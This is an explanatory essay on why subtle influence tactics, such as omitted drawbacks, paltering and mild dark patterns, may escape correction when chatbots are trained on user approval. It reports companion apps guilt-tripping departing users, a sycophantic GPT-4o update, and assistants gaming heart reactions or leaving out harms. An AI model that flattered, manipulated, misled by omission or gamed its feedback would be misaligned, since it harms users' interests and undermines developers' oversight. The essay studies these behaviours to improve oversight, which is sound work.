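# Why the least noticeable influence tactics may be the most concerning to align against

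## The claim and the background it needs

An influence tactic is a way of presenting, wording or arranging something that changes what a person believes, wants or does. Advertisers, shops and websites have long used such tactics, and AI chatbots now use them too. Companies find out about some of them when people complain, leave bad ratings or cancel. This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend and in their interests, because developers train chatbots partly on what people approve of. If people object only to influence they notice and dislike, their feedback may help developers correct crude tactics but leave less noticeable ones in place.

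Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot they are about to log off, and it answers, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Another user tells a general-purpose assistant that they plan to lock their savings into a five-year account. The assistant warmly calls this a disciplined choice and explains the interest rate correctly, but leaves out the charge for withdrawing money early. The first user seems more likely to complain, because the second may not know about the charge.

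The answer is probably the first, because the plea is hard to miss and many people would find it unpleasant. The saver got a friendly reply in which every sentence was true. If they have to pay the charge two years later, they may blame the bank or themselves, and they may have given the reply a thumbs-up long before then.

The plea is real. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 goodbyes to each of six companion apps. Five of the apps answered with some form of emotional pressure in 37% of cases, and the sixth, a wellness app, never did. The researchers also asked 1,137 American adults to imagine receiving such replies. On a 100-point scale, their average intention to quit the app was 70 after the plea and 46 after a neutral goodbye, and their intention to speak badly of it was 62 after the plea and 35 after a neutral goodbye.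 A gentler message, in which the chatbot said it had one more thing to say before the user left, raised neither. Yet in an earlier experiment with live chats, the gentler message kept people for 98 seconds after their goodbye, compared with 42 seconds for the plea and 16 for a neutral farewell. People did rate the gentler message as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so they had some sense of what it was doing, but they didn't mind enough to want to leave.

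The savings example is invented, but training can produce omissions of that kind. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on the approval of simulated users. It learned to omit the bad consequences of harmful actions those users were considering. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. On one benchmark, paltering rose by 57.8% after training on human approval, and evaluators' satisfaction rose too.

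### The argument

The contrast between the two chatbots can be turned into an argument with four premises.

1. Some influence tactics change people without their resenting it, either because they miss the influence or because they notice it and do not mind.
2. User feedback (ratings, complaints, cancellations and other signs of what users like or dislike) registers only what users notice and mind.
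3. Developers who shape a system with that feedback therefore remove the tactics users resent and keep the ones they do not.
4. The tactics that remain do enough harm to matter.

The conclusion is that oversight should focus more on influence that users don't resent. Oversight here means checks by developers, auditors or regulators that do not depend on users complaining. The claim is about where to direct limited attention, so someone can accept it and still think that a chatbot which begs people to stay is doing something wrong.

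The argument comes from consumer research on dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they would not make under a neutral design. It needs all four premises, and different evidence bears on each. The first premise would be false if influence that nobody resents were also too weak to change anyone. Two later sections test this premise, one by comparing mild and aggressive dark patterns on ordinary websites, and the other by examining subliminal influence, which uses stimuli too brief or faint for people to perceive consciously. A section on definitions comes before both, because failing to notice an influence is different from not minding it.

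Premises 2 and 3 concern how people's reactions affect a system's behaviour. The section on training and user approval examines both with a formal model. Premise 4 depends on the size of the effects. The section on how often people notice AI influence has the most direct evidence, including a 2026 field experiment in which persuasion inserted into conversations about other things had very little effect. Even if all four premises hold, resented tactics might still do more damage than unnoticed ones and deserve more of an overseer's time. Separate sections cover that possibility and how overseers could find influence that users do not report.

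### How training on human approval works

A language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it makes a poor assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a large model asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then continued with unrelated text about an international convention on plant varieties. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through further training, called post-training.

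Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one part of post-training and has three steps. Developers first train a language model on example questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. They then collect human judgements. Usually, a person sees a prompt with two replies and picks the better one, and developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. Finally, the language model writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

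The reward model gives each reply a single number. In the most common version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the difference between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same prompt. If the scores are equal, the person is equally likely to pick either reply. If A leads by one point, the chance that the person picks A is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. During training, developers adjust the reward model so that it assigns a high probability to the choices people made. The formula has no term for truth or for the reader's interests, so these affect the score only as far as they affected people's choices. For example, leaving out a drawback lowers a reply's score only if raters tended to notice such gaps and mark them down.

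The score is therefore a proxy, and an assistant can do well on it without improving. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the social chatbots that Meta built for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For the twelfth, a reward model trained on user conversations scored the new replies above the old ones 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure. But in the live test, engagement among people who used the chatbots fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning that the chatbot has learned to score well on the reward model instead of satisfying users.

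### Paid raters and users

It matters whose approval goes into the reward model. Companies often hire raters through specialised vendors and, as Lambert describes, agree on long written instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases. Raters compare replies side by side and may record how strongly they prefer one. This is slow and expensive. In *Lecture 7* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert puts the price of one human preference judgement at one to ten dollars or more.

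Users constantly judge replies without pay. They press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add a heart, choose between two replies, or keep typing. Most of these signals concern a single reply, not a comparison. Users follow no guidelines when giving them, and only those who feel moved to react do so. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages on Meta's general assistant received a heart. The hearts clustered in companionable chats, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

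Han and colleagues also tested what happens when such reactions become a training target. They built a reward model that predicted hearts and trained three versions of the assistant, varying only the weight given to this model alongside the usual scores for helpfulness and safety. In live use, a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a larger one raised it by 28%. The replies became more positive and bubbly, and the scores for helpfulness and safety slipped. When the researchers optimised too hard for hearts, the result was feedback gaming, which means winning good ratings by exploiting the rater instead of serving them. The assistant repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted hearts without helping anyone.

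Users know why they asked and they live with the result, so in some respects they can judge a reply better than paid raters can. But they usually rate it within moments of reading it, before most results arrive. Williams and colleagues list this short-sightedness among the reasons why user feedback goes wrong, along with people's preference for replies that support their existing views and their inability to see everything a chatbot has done. All three could apply to the saver, who hears praise for a plan they already favour and does not know about the charge.

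Paid raters have blind spots too. A rater who has never read the account's terms won't notice that the charge is missing either. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, can also enter through paid comparisons because, as Lambert points out, it often reflects human weaknesses that nobody thought to cover in the instructions. But paying raters lets a company change those instructions. It can tell raters to look for missing drawbacks, but it has no such control over why a user presses a button. Meta's social chatbot team made a similar choice. Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so they took their main reward from trained annotators and gave user reactions a supporting role.

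### Written rules and AI-generated data

Human approval is no longer the only thing that shapes an assistant. Many developers now write down how they want a model to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a constitution, and its early "constitutional AI" method used a model to criticise and compare replies according to written principles.

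AI models now also do much of the work that people once did, including writing training prompts, drafting model answers and judging which of two replies is better. Lambert estimates that an AI judgement costs under one cent, and passes on a rule of thumb that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgements are consistent but can carry the same bias into every example. For mathematics and code, developers can often reward answers that pass an automatic check, without relying on human or AI judgements.

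According to Lambert, AI-written data has largely replaced human writing as the source of example answers for training, but leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes human feedback as central to post-training, and adds that most preference data records what people want in the short term. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact mixture. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the criteria used in ChatGPT's training: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. How strongly premise 3 applies to a given product depends on how much weight its training gives to whether users like the answers. A written rule against leaving out important drawbacks would counteract the influence of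 user approval if whoever scores the replies can recognise an omission.

### What oversight adds

An evaluation can detect a tactic without waiting for an annoyed user to complain, as long as someone has decided what to look for. A tester who has read the terms of the savings account can ask the assistant about it a hundred times and count the replies that mention the withdrawal charge. Outside auditors and regulators can do the same, which helps when a developer earns money from the tactic. Companion apps, for instance, get most of their revenue from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their developers have reason to keep people chatting.

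Developers already run several checks of this sort before releasing a model. OpenAI describes test sets for ability and behaviour, safety evaluations that can block a launch, red teaming (in which people try to provoke bad behaviour), and long informal sessions in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it comes across. It also runs small trials that compare real users' ratings and habits across versions. These trials are part of the same review, but they are still user feedback.

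In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update had been trained with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. It did well on the standard tests, and users in the trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update. The company later thought that the extra signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

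The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days, after watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. So at least some users could see the fault. The experts had noticed something before release that the trial ratings did not show, and the wider public's reactions then helped to confirm it. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over signs of bad behaviour, even when the trials with users look good.

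## What it means for influence to be unnoticed or unresented

People who tried OpenAI's flattering update in April 2025 could see the praise. They may not have noticed that it made them more confident in a bad idea, or that the model praised them because training had rewarded replies people like. A person can notice an influence without noticing its effect or its cause, and whether they resent it is a separate question.

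### Three things a person can miss

The stimulus is whatever influences the person, such as a phrase, a picture or the order of a list. People miss stimuli that are too brief or faint to perceive, which a later section covers, but they also miss omissions. The saver in the earlier example can read the assistant's whole reply without noticing that it doesn't mention the withdrawal charge.

The effect of influence is the change in what a person believes, wants or does. They can miss it by not realising that they have changed, or by knowing what they now think but not what led them to it.

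The purpose of an influence is the reason someone exerts it. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes messages that Uber's app showed to drivers who were about to stop work. One message told a driver they were $10 away from making $330. A driver can read this, and even notice that it kept them on the road, without realising that $330 is an arbitrary figure and that the message works because people dislike stopping short of a goal.

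The classic psychological evidence on missed effects is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which reviewed studies of how well people report the causes of their own behaviour and added new experiments. Nisbett and Wilson found that people could be unaware of a stimulus, of their response to it, or of the link between the two. The last two are both ways of missing the effect. The paper does not cover purpose.

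In one study in their review, Goethals and Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on busing, the practice of transporting children between schools to achieve racial integration. They later put the students into discussion groups of three who agreed with one another, along with a fourth student who secretly worked for the researchers and argued the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. On average, the former supporters remembered having opposed busing from the start, and no student reported that the discussion had changed their position.

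Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments mostly concerned the link between stimulus and response. In one, they asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

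In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which hinted at answers to later questions. Learning "ocean" and "moon" together, for example, made students more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such hints, the share giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

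Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer the causes of their choices from what would plausibly lead someone to choose that way, rather than observing those causes directly. People are therefore right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is obscure or seems too trivial to matter. If this is correct, users will tend to complain about obvious influences. Someone who regrets a purchase is likely to blame a pushy message and unlikely to blame the order in which an assistant listed the products.

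The evidence has limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have felt silly. Position may have been only one of several causes, in which case shoppers who gave another reason were partly right. The researchers had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Other psychologists later disputed some of the statistics in this line of work and argued that people do have some access to the causes of their judgements. The argument about oversight can still hold, because it depends only on the weaker claim that people often misjudge what influenced them.

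### Not noticing and not minding

People cannot resent an influence they do not notice, but they also notice many influences without resenting them. A runner might welcome an app's praise, for example, while shoppers merely tolerate special offers. Resentment can also come later, when someone learns what happened or suffers from it. In *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts that in 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether it could change the emotions they expressed. Users who did not know about the experiment could object to it only afterwards.

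Late resentment can follow an influence that the person missed, welcomed or tolerated at the time:

| At the time, the person... | ...and never resents it | ...but resents it later |
|---|---|---|
| does not notice the influence | A shopper prefers a pair of stockings because it is on the right | A saver discovers a withdrawal charge that an assistant left out |
| notices and welcomes it | A runner enjoys an app's praise and runs more often | A novelist enjoys an assistant's praise, then collects forty rejections |
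| notices and tolerates it | A customer sees a pre-ticked box for a newsletter and leaves it | A customer leaves a pre-ticked box for automatic renewal, then pays for an unwanted year |

A rating given at the time would not record an objection in any of these cases. The people in the right-hand column may complain eventually, but only if they trace the harm to the influence, and the novelist may well blame the publishers instead.

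People often notice an influence without resenting it, and they can also resent one they have partly missed. A shopper may find a countdown clock irritating and give the website a bad rating, without realising that the clock hurried them into buying. People can even object to an effect that never occurred. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a short documentary, some of them while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on how the students rated the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. The number of complaints about a tactic is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes people.

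### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation includes only hidden influence or also flattery and pressure that people can see, so an overseer looking for manipulation must decide which definition to use.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion openly offers someone reasons or incentives and leaves the choice to them. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one, and the person knows it. Manipulation steers a decision without the person understanding how. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. Some friends parade fine martinis in front of this person, who gives in. Susser and colleagues don't count this as manipulation, because the person can see what the friends are doing and weigh it. Other friends know the person worries about gaining weight, so they post articles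 about the calories in alcohol where the person is likely to see them, and the person reads them and decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues consider this manipulation, even though the decision is a good one. The person would feel manipulated if they found out why the articles were there.

Sunstein has objected that it is hard to say what must be visible for an influence not to be hidden. He asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that people only need to be able to rely on ordinary assumptions, such as that health officials want to discourage smoking. If the alcohol industry had bribed the officials to drive people from smoking towards drinking, the influence would be hidden, even though everyone could see the picture and feel the disgust. Their definition thus covers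 cases where people miss the purpose of an influence, as well as cases where they miss the stimulus or its effect. But it also requires that someone intended to hide the influence and succeeded.

In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that manipulation can be open. In one of his examples, an expert in online marketing keeps seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how and why companies are targeting her, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also cites a father who openly makes his daughter feel guilty until she cancels a trip. Susser and colleagues had already denied that such guilt trips were manipulation, so examples alone do not settle whether manipulation must be hidden.

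Klenk also objects to where the definition puts responsibility. Suppose a car salesperson tries to exploit a buyer's pride, and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation must be hidden, no manipulation took place, even though the same tactic would have counted as manipulation if the buyer hadn't noticed. Klenk worries that this view encourages governments to teach the public to be alert instead of restraining manipulators. Susser and colleagues have a partial answer, because they separately define manipulative practices as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. An overseer could forbid such a practice without checking whether each buyer fell for it.

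Klenk defines manipulation by carelessness rather than hiddenness. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons they have for doing so. Reminders from a meditation app are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they show users why meditating is worthwhile, but they are if the designers would have sent them whether or not they did this, because they increase use of the app. Klenk does not think that manipulation in this sense, which parents constantly use with small children, is always wrong.

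*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2016) defines an influence as manipulative if it does too little to get people to reflect and deliberate before they choose. This definition can include visible influences, but it doesn't specify how much an influence must do to encourage reflection. Susser and colleagues object that the answer depends on values. Klenk adds that people often have good reasons for unreflective feelings and actions, so an appeal to those need not be manipulative.

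In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulators try to cause mistakes, by making someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. They might cause a false belief, for instance, or more guilt than the situation warrants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that nagging and peer pressure can work without any trick, which is a difficulty for theories of this kind. Noggle's newer theory, defended in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), treats giving in to such pressure as a mistake too, because the person acts against their own better judgement. A parent who buys a teenager a phone to stop the nagging may still believe it is a bad idea.

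### Manipulation that nobody intended

These theories mainly describe how people influence each other. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) consider AI systems that manipulate users even though no designer intended it. They divide manipulation into incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and discuss how researchers might measure each.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward during training. To find such an incentive, researchers can draw a diagram of causes and effects and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person. An assistant that learns from user ratings has such a path. Its praise makes a user feel good about a plan, the user presses thumbs-up, and the reward rises. Even with this incentive, the system may not learn to influence people, because training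 may be too short or the data too limited.

As Carroll and colleagues use the word, a system has intent if observers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective, whether or not it is conscious. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence. Without some notion of intent, a system that once misled a user by chance would count as manipulative, but in 2023 researchers had no agreed way to measure intent.

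Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The simplest measure is to ask people, but they may be mistaken, and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Nisbett and Wilson's word experiment illustrates both problems. When the researchers asked directly whether the memorised pairs had affected the answers, about a third of the students said they probably had. For some target words, nobody reported an influence. For another, the number of students who reported an influence was 2.4 times the number the pairs had probably swayed.

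Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. When people know about an influence, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion if those people meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they do not. That leaves no obvious place for influence that people merely tolerate. A customer who sees a pre-ticked box and leaves it alone has hardly given meaningful assent, but "coercion" seems far too strong a word.

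### Five hard cases

When a doctor recommends an operation in a calm, reassuring voice, the patient can hear the tone and guess why the doctor is using it. For Susser and colleagues, the tone is therefore not manipulation unless the doctor has a hidden motive, such as selling an unnecessary operation. For Noggle, it depends on whether the calm suits the danger. Under Sunstein's definition, the tone could count as non-manipulative, since frightened people may find it harder to think. Klenk's definition is the strictest here. Under it, a doctor who would use the same tone whether or not it helped the patient see the reasons for operating is being manipulative, even if the operation is a good idea.

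The tone might also have no effect. Nisbett and Wilson asked 75 students to predict how much electric shock they would accept in an experiment, and told some of them that the shocks would do "no permanent damage". The phrase did not affect their predictions, although most of the students who read it thought it had. The doctor's choice of words may matter more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing. A patient who hears only one of them is unlikely to notice its effect.

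Some guilt-tripping is open. The companion chatbot that begged a user not to leave is one example, and another is confirmshaming, where a website's button for refusing an offer makes the user feel guilty. Klenk would call both manipulative if the designers did not care whether the guilt reflected any real reason to stay or buy. Noggle would too, if the guilt was excessive or the user gave in against their better judgement. Susser and colleagues would say that pressure people can see and resist gives them bad reasons but does not manipulate them. Carroll and colleagues would classify it as coercion if the user did not assent.

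Researchers who study websites count confirmshaming as a dark pattern without settling this dispute. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) compares 19 definitions of dark patterns. Only one explicitly requires that users be unaware of what is happening, and four require that users be harmed.

Suppose an assistant calls a user's mediocre poem brilliant. If the user believes it, their false belief is a mistake in Noggle's sense, and they have probably missed the reason for the praise. If they know that the assistant flatters everyone and enjoy it anyway, nothing is hidden, and Carroll and colleagues might call it persuasion. Klenk's definition could still apply, if an assistant can count as having aims, because the assistant would have praised a worse poem just as much.

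Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) includes flattery among ordinary examples of manipulation, but flattery may do no harm. A poet who writes for pleasure may lose nothing by enjoying flattery about the poems, though one who quits a job because of it may lose a great deal. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, counts soothing someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier as manipulation, and he denies that manipulation is even typically bad.

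Some countries register people as organ donors unless they opt out, which greatly increases registration because changing a setting takes effort. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this could be beneficial manipulation, though they note that some would see harm in any influence that bypasses a person's own deliberation. For Susser and colleagues, whether the default is manipulative depends on whether it is hidden and exploits people's inertia. Klenk would ask whether officials cared about showing people the reasons for donating or only wanted more donors.

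Inevitable influence can still be objectionable if someone uses it for a bad purpose. Defenders of defaults sometimes argue that a form must have some default, so choosing a useful one cannot be manipulative. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's counterexample, passengers on a crowded train inevitably bump into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

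A user asks for savings accounts, and the assistant lists three but omits a similar one with no withdrawal charge. No list can include everything, so the omission matters only if the missing account would have been important to this user. If so, the user has chosen based on a false picture of what was available, as in Noggle's theory. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, a summary of his book, Sunstein writes that manipulation might hide crucial information or bury key terms in fine print.

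For Susser and colleagues, whether the omission is manipulation depends on how it came about. If the bank paid the developer to leave out a competitor, it is manipulation, because someone meant to hide the influence. If the assistant learned from ratings that users prefer short lists of familiar banks, nobody meant to hide anything, and their definition does not apply. The user cannot tell these situations apart and loses the same amount of money in both. Carroll and colleagues treat a similar case, a search engine that hides results, as coercive because it limits what its users can choose from. This is hard to reconcile with their view that coerced people know about the influence.

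### What the theories imply for the argument

An overseer using Susser and colleagues' definition would look for influence that users miss, which is part of what the argument recommends. But the definition would exclude influence that people notice and do not mind, such as enjoyable flattery. It would also exclude tactics that arise in training without anyone intending them, which the argument is largely about.

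Klenk's idea of carelessness fits training on approval better. A reward based on approval can favour a reply whether or not it shows users their reasons, and whether or not they notice its influence. An overseer using this idea would look at how a tactic arose. But Klenk's definition also covers much harmless selling and parenting, so finding that an assistant is manipulative in this sense does not show that it is worth correcting.

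On Noggle's theory, some harmful influence goes unresented because people who hold a false belief usually do not know that it is false. But a mistake can be trivial, or even happen to benefit the person who makes it. Sunstein comes closer to supporting premise 4. He objects that manipulation disrespects people's autonomy and dignity, and that it can lead them to choices that serve the manipulator's welfare instead of their own. An overseer can look for signs of the second harm, such as savers who pay charges they could have avoided.

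Someone might reply that hidden influence is harmful in itself. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser and colleagues argue that online manipulation can cost people money, but its deeper harm is to their autonomy. This view would make premise 4 easier to defend, but it would not help an overseer much in deciding which influence to address first, since a hidden push towards one brand of shampoo and a hidden push away from medical treatment both interfere with autonomy. The overseer would also need some measure of how much damage each does.

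Carroll and colleagues keep covertness and harm separate. They quote a definition on which an action harms a person overall if the person would have been better off without it. On that definition, the same omission can harm a saver who needs the money early and pays the charge, but not one who never touches the account. Whether the first saver was harmed also depends on what would have happened otherwise. With a more complete reply, they might have chosen a different account. With no assistant at all, they might have opened the same account after seeing an advertisement, and then the assistant would have made them no worse off.

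## Mild and aggressive dark patterns compared

Premise 1 says that some tactics change people without their resenting it. To test this, researchers need to measure both how many people a tactic influences and how much people mind it in the same experiment. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019) did so in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* by offering people a service that did not exist and varying how hard it was to refuse.

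### The fake identity-theft plan

A sample of 1,963 adults, chosen to resemble the American population, took an online survey about privacy. Near the end, the researchers told everyone that their answers showed a heightened concern about privacy and that they were now signed up for an identity theft protection plan. The plan would be free for six months and then cost either $2.99 or $8.99 a month. To make the bill seem real, the researchers claimed to have worked out each person's postal address. Everyone could then decline the plan, and only afterwards learned that it was fictitious.

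People in the control group saw one screen with two buttons, "Accept" and "Decline".

The mild group saw a screen with "Accept and continue (recommended)" already selected. The alternative, "Other options", led to a second screen, where people who wanted to refuse had to choose the statement "I do not want to protect my data or credit history". They then had to give a reason, by typing one or picking from a list of mostly feeble ones, such as "My credit rating is already bad". The list also included a last chance to sign up.

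The aggressive group began with the same two screens. People who kept refusing then had to go through three pages about the dangers of identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown before they could move on. They then had to answer a trick question about whether they were sure they wanted to decline, with the options "Yes" and "No, cancel". Anyone who clicked "No, cancel" to cancel the plan accepted it instead. Those who got past this question reached the same list of reasons as the mild group.

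At the end, people rated their mood from 1 (happy and relaxed) to 7 (aggravated and annoyed), how free they had felt to refuse, and how interested they were in a follow-up study. They could also write comments.

| | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11.3% | 25.8% | 41.9% |
| Accepted, counting people who left as refusals | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Mood (1 to 7, higher is worse) | 2.96 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
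| Wrote an angry comment | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Left during these screens | n/a | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Felt free to refuse (1 to 7) | 6.21 | 5.81 | 4.74 |
| Interested in a follow-up study (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 4.11 | 3.97 |

The mild group's acceptance rate of 25.8% is 2.28 times 11.3%, which is an increase of 128%, not the 228% stated in the 2019 draft. The aggressive version multiplied acceptance by 3.7.

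Compared with the neutral screen, the mild tactics raised acceptance by 14.5 percentage points and worsened average mood by 0.09, though the change in mood could easily be due to chance. The aggressive tactics raised acceptance by 30.6 points, about twice as much, and worsened mood by 0.98, about eleven times as much. The people who quit also gave up their payment for a survey they had nearly finished.

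The mild version did cause some backlash. People who saw it felt a little less free to refuse than the control group did, and they were less interested in a follow-up study. The mild and aggressive groups did not reliably differ in their interest in the follow-up. This could matter to a company, which might care more about whether customers will come back than about a passing mood.

People were about as likely to accept the plan at $8.99 a month as at $2.99, whichever screens they saw. Luguri and Strahilevitz suggest that a higher price may have made the free trial look more valuable. Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, suggest instead that people may not have believed they would ever have to pay, since nobody had asked for their card details. If so, the acceptance rates are probably higher than they would be in a real shop, though this would apply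 to all three groups.

### The case for regulating subtle tactics

Luguri and Strahilevitz conclude that the case for regulation is strongest for subtle dark patterns. They expect a company that annoys its customers to lose sales and goodwill, which gives it some reason to hold back. A company that uses mild tactics gets the extra sales without the backlash, so it has little commercial reason to stop unless the law creates one. The argument about AI feedback has the same structure, with bad ratings and cancellations in place of lost customers.

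They also propose that the law treat a design as unlawful if it more than doubles the rate at which people accept an offer, compared with a neutral design. Above that threshold, more than half of the people who accepted would probably have refused under the neutral design, so the design more likely than not changed the decision of any one of them. Both versions in the experiment would break this rule. Because the rule relies on counting choices, a regulator could apply it to a tactic that nobody complains about.

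In slides for California's privacy regulator, also titled *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Strahilevitz (2022) added a principle of symmetry. For example, a company that keeps asking people to turn on location tracking would have to ask just as often whether those who had turned it on wanted to turn it off.

The experiment supports the conclusion less directly than the headline numbers suggest, partly because it measured resentment but not noticing. Nobody asked participants whether they had spotted the preselected button or guessed why it was there. *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues, 2021) cites Luguri and Strahilevitz as having shown that mild dark patterns more easily go unnoticed, but this experiment could not show that. The lower ratings for freedom to refuse suggest that some people sensed the pressure. Premise 1 covers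 both noticed and unnoticed pressure.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of aggressive tactics, because the aggressive group saw the mild screens first. Of the 217 people in that group who accepted, 163 did so on the two screens both groups saw, before seeing a countdown or trick question. Of everyone who began the aggressive version, 28% had accepted by then, and the later screens brought the total to 37%. In the mild group, 25% accepted on the same two screens, so about three points of the aggressive group's lead were due to chance.

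The later screens therefore persuaded 54 more people to accept. But 65 people left the aggressive version, about 56 more than would have left at the mild group's rate, so in this experiment the extra pressure drove away roughly as many people as it won over. Most of the increase in acceptance came from the first screen, which had a preselected button, the word "recommended" and no plain way to decline. That screen alone roughly doubled acceptance, which supports the view that small design choices deserve attention.

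The shared screens also make a result about mood harder to interpret. Among people who accepted the plan, those in the aggressive group were no more annoyed than those in the other groups. All the extra annoyance came from people who refused. Luguri and Strahilevitz take this to mean that dark patterns cause no emotional backlash when they succeed. But three-quarters of the people who accepted in the aggressive group never saw an aggressive screen, so they had little to be annoyed about, while those who refused had to go through every screen. The result therefore doesn't show how people feel after a countdown or a trick question has worked on them. It does show a problem with relying on complaints, because the angriest people were those the tactics had failed to persuade.

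The aggressive version still got more people to accept the offer, by 37% to 25% even if everyone who left counts as a refusal. A company that cared only about the immediate sale would therefore choose it. Backlash restrains a company only if it depends on repeat customers or its reputation.

Luguri and Strahilevitz's examples suggest that this restraint is often weak. When one of them bought a month of Sony's online gaming service, the subscription was set to renew automatically at $10 a month, twice the monthly price of a year's membership. Turning renewal off at the start meant getting through at least five screens and logging in again. Sony used this design even though it is a large company with returning customers. The experiment supports the claim that aggressive tactics face more commercial resistance than mild ones, but not that the resistance is enough to eliminate them. A later section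 tries to estimate whether the remaining harm is greater than the harm from mild tactics.

### Testing tactics separately

In the final version of their article, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) included a second experiment that separated the tactics bundled together in the first. They offered 3,777 American adults a similar plan, with one free month followed by a charge of $8.99 or $38.99 a month. Each person saw between zero and three dark patterns, in random combinations.

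Some of the dark patterns changed the buttons. The researchers labelled the "accept" button as recommended, selected it in advance, or replaced "decline" with "other options". Other patterns changed the message. One put the price in small grey print at the bottom of the page, and another said that 1,657 other participants had already accepted. A third said only three memberships were left and the offer would expire in 60 seconds. A fourth let people refuse only by choosing "I don't care about protecting my data or credit history".

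According to Strahilevitz, the shaming button and the claim about other participants had no significant effect on people's mood, and the hidden price and the false urgency improved it. The hidden price probably improved mood because a free gift is more pleasant when the bill is hard to see. If people had rated the offer at that moment, and their ratings had followed their mood, the page that obscured the price would have scored better than the honest one, and a developer who learned from those ratings would have kept it.

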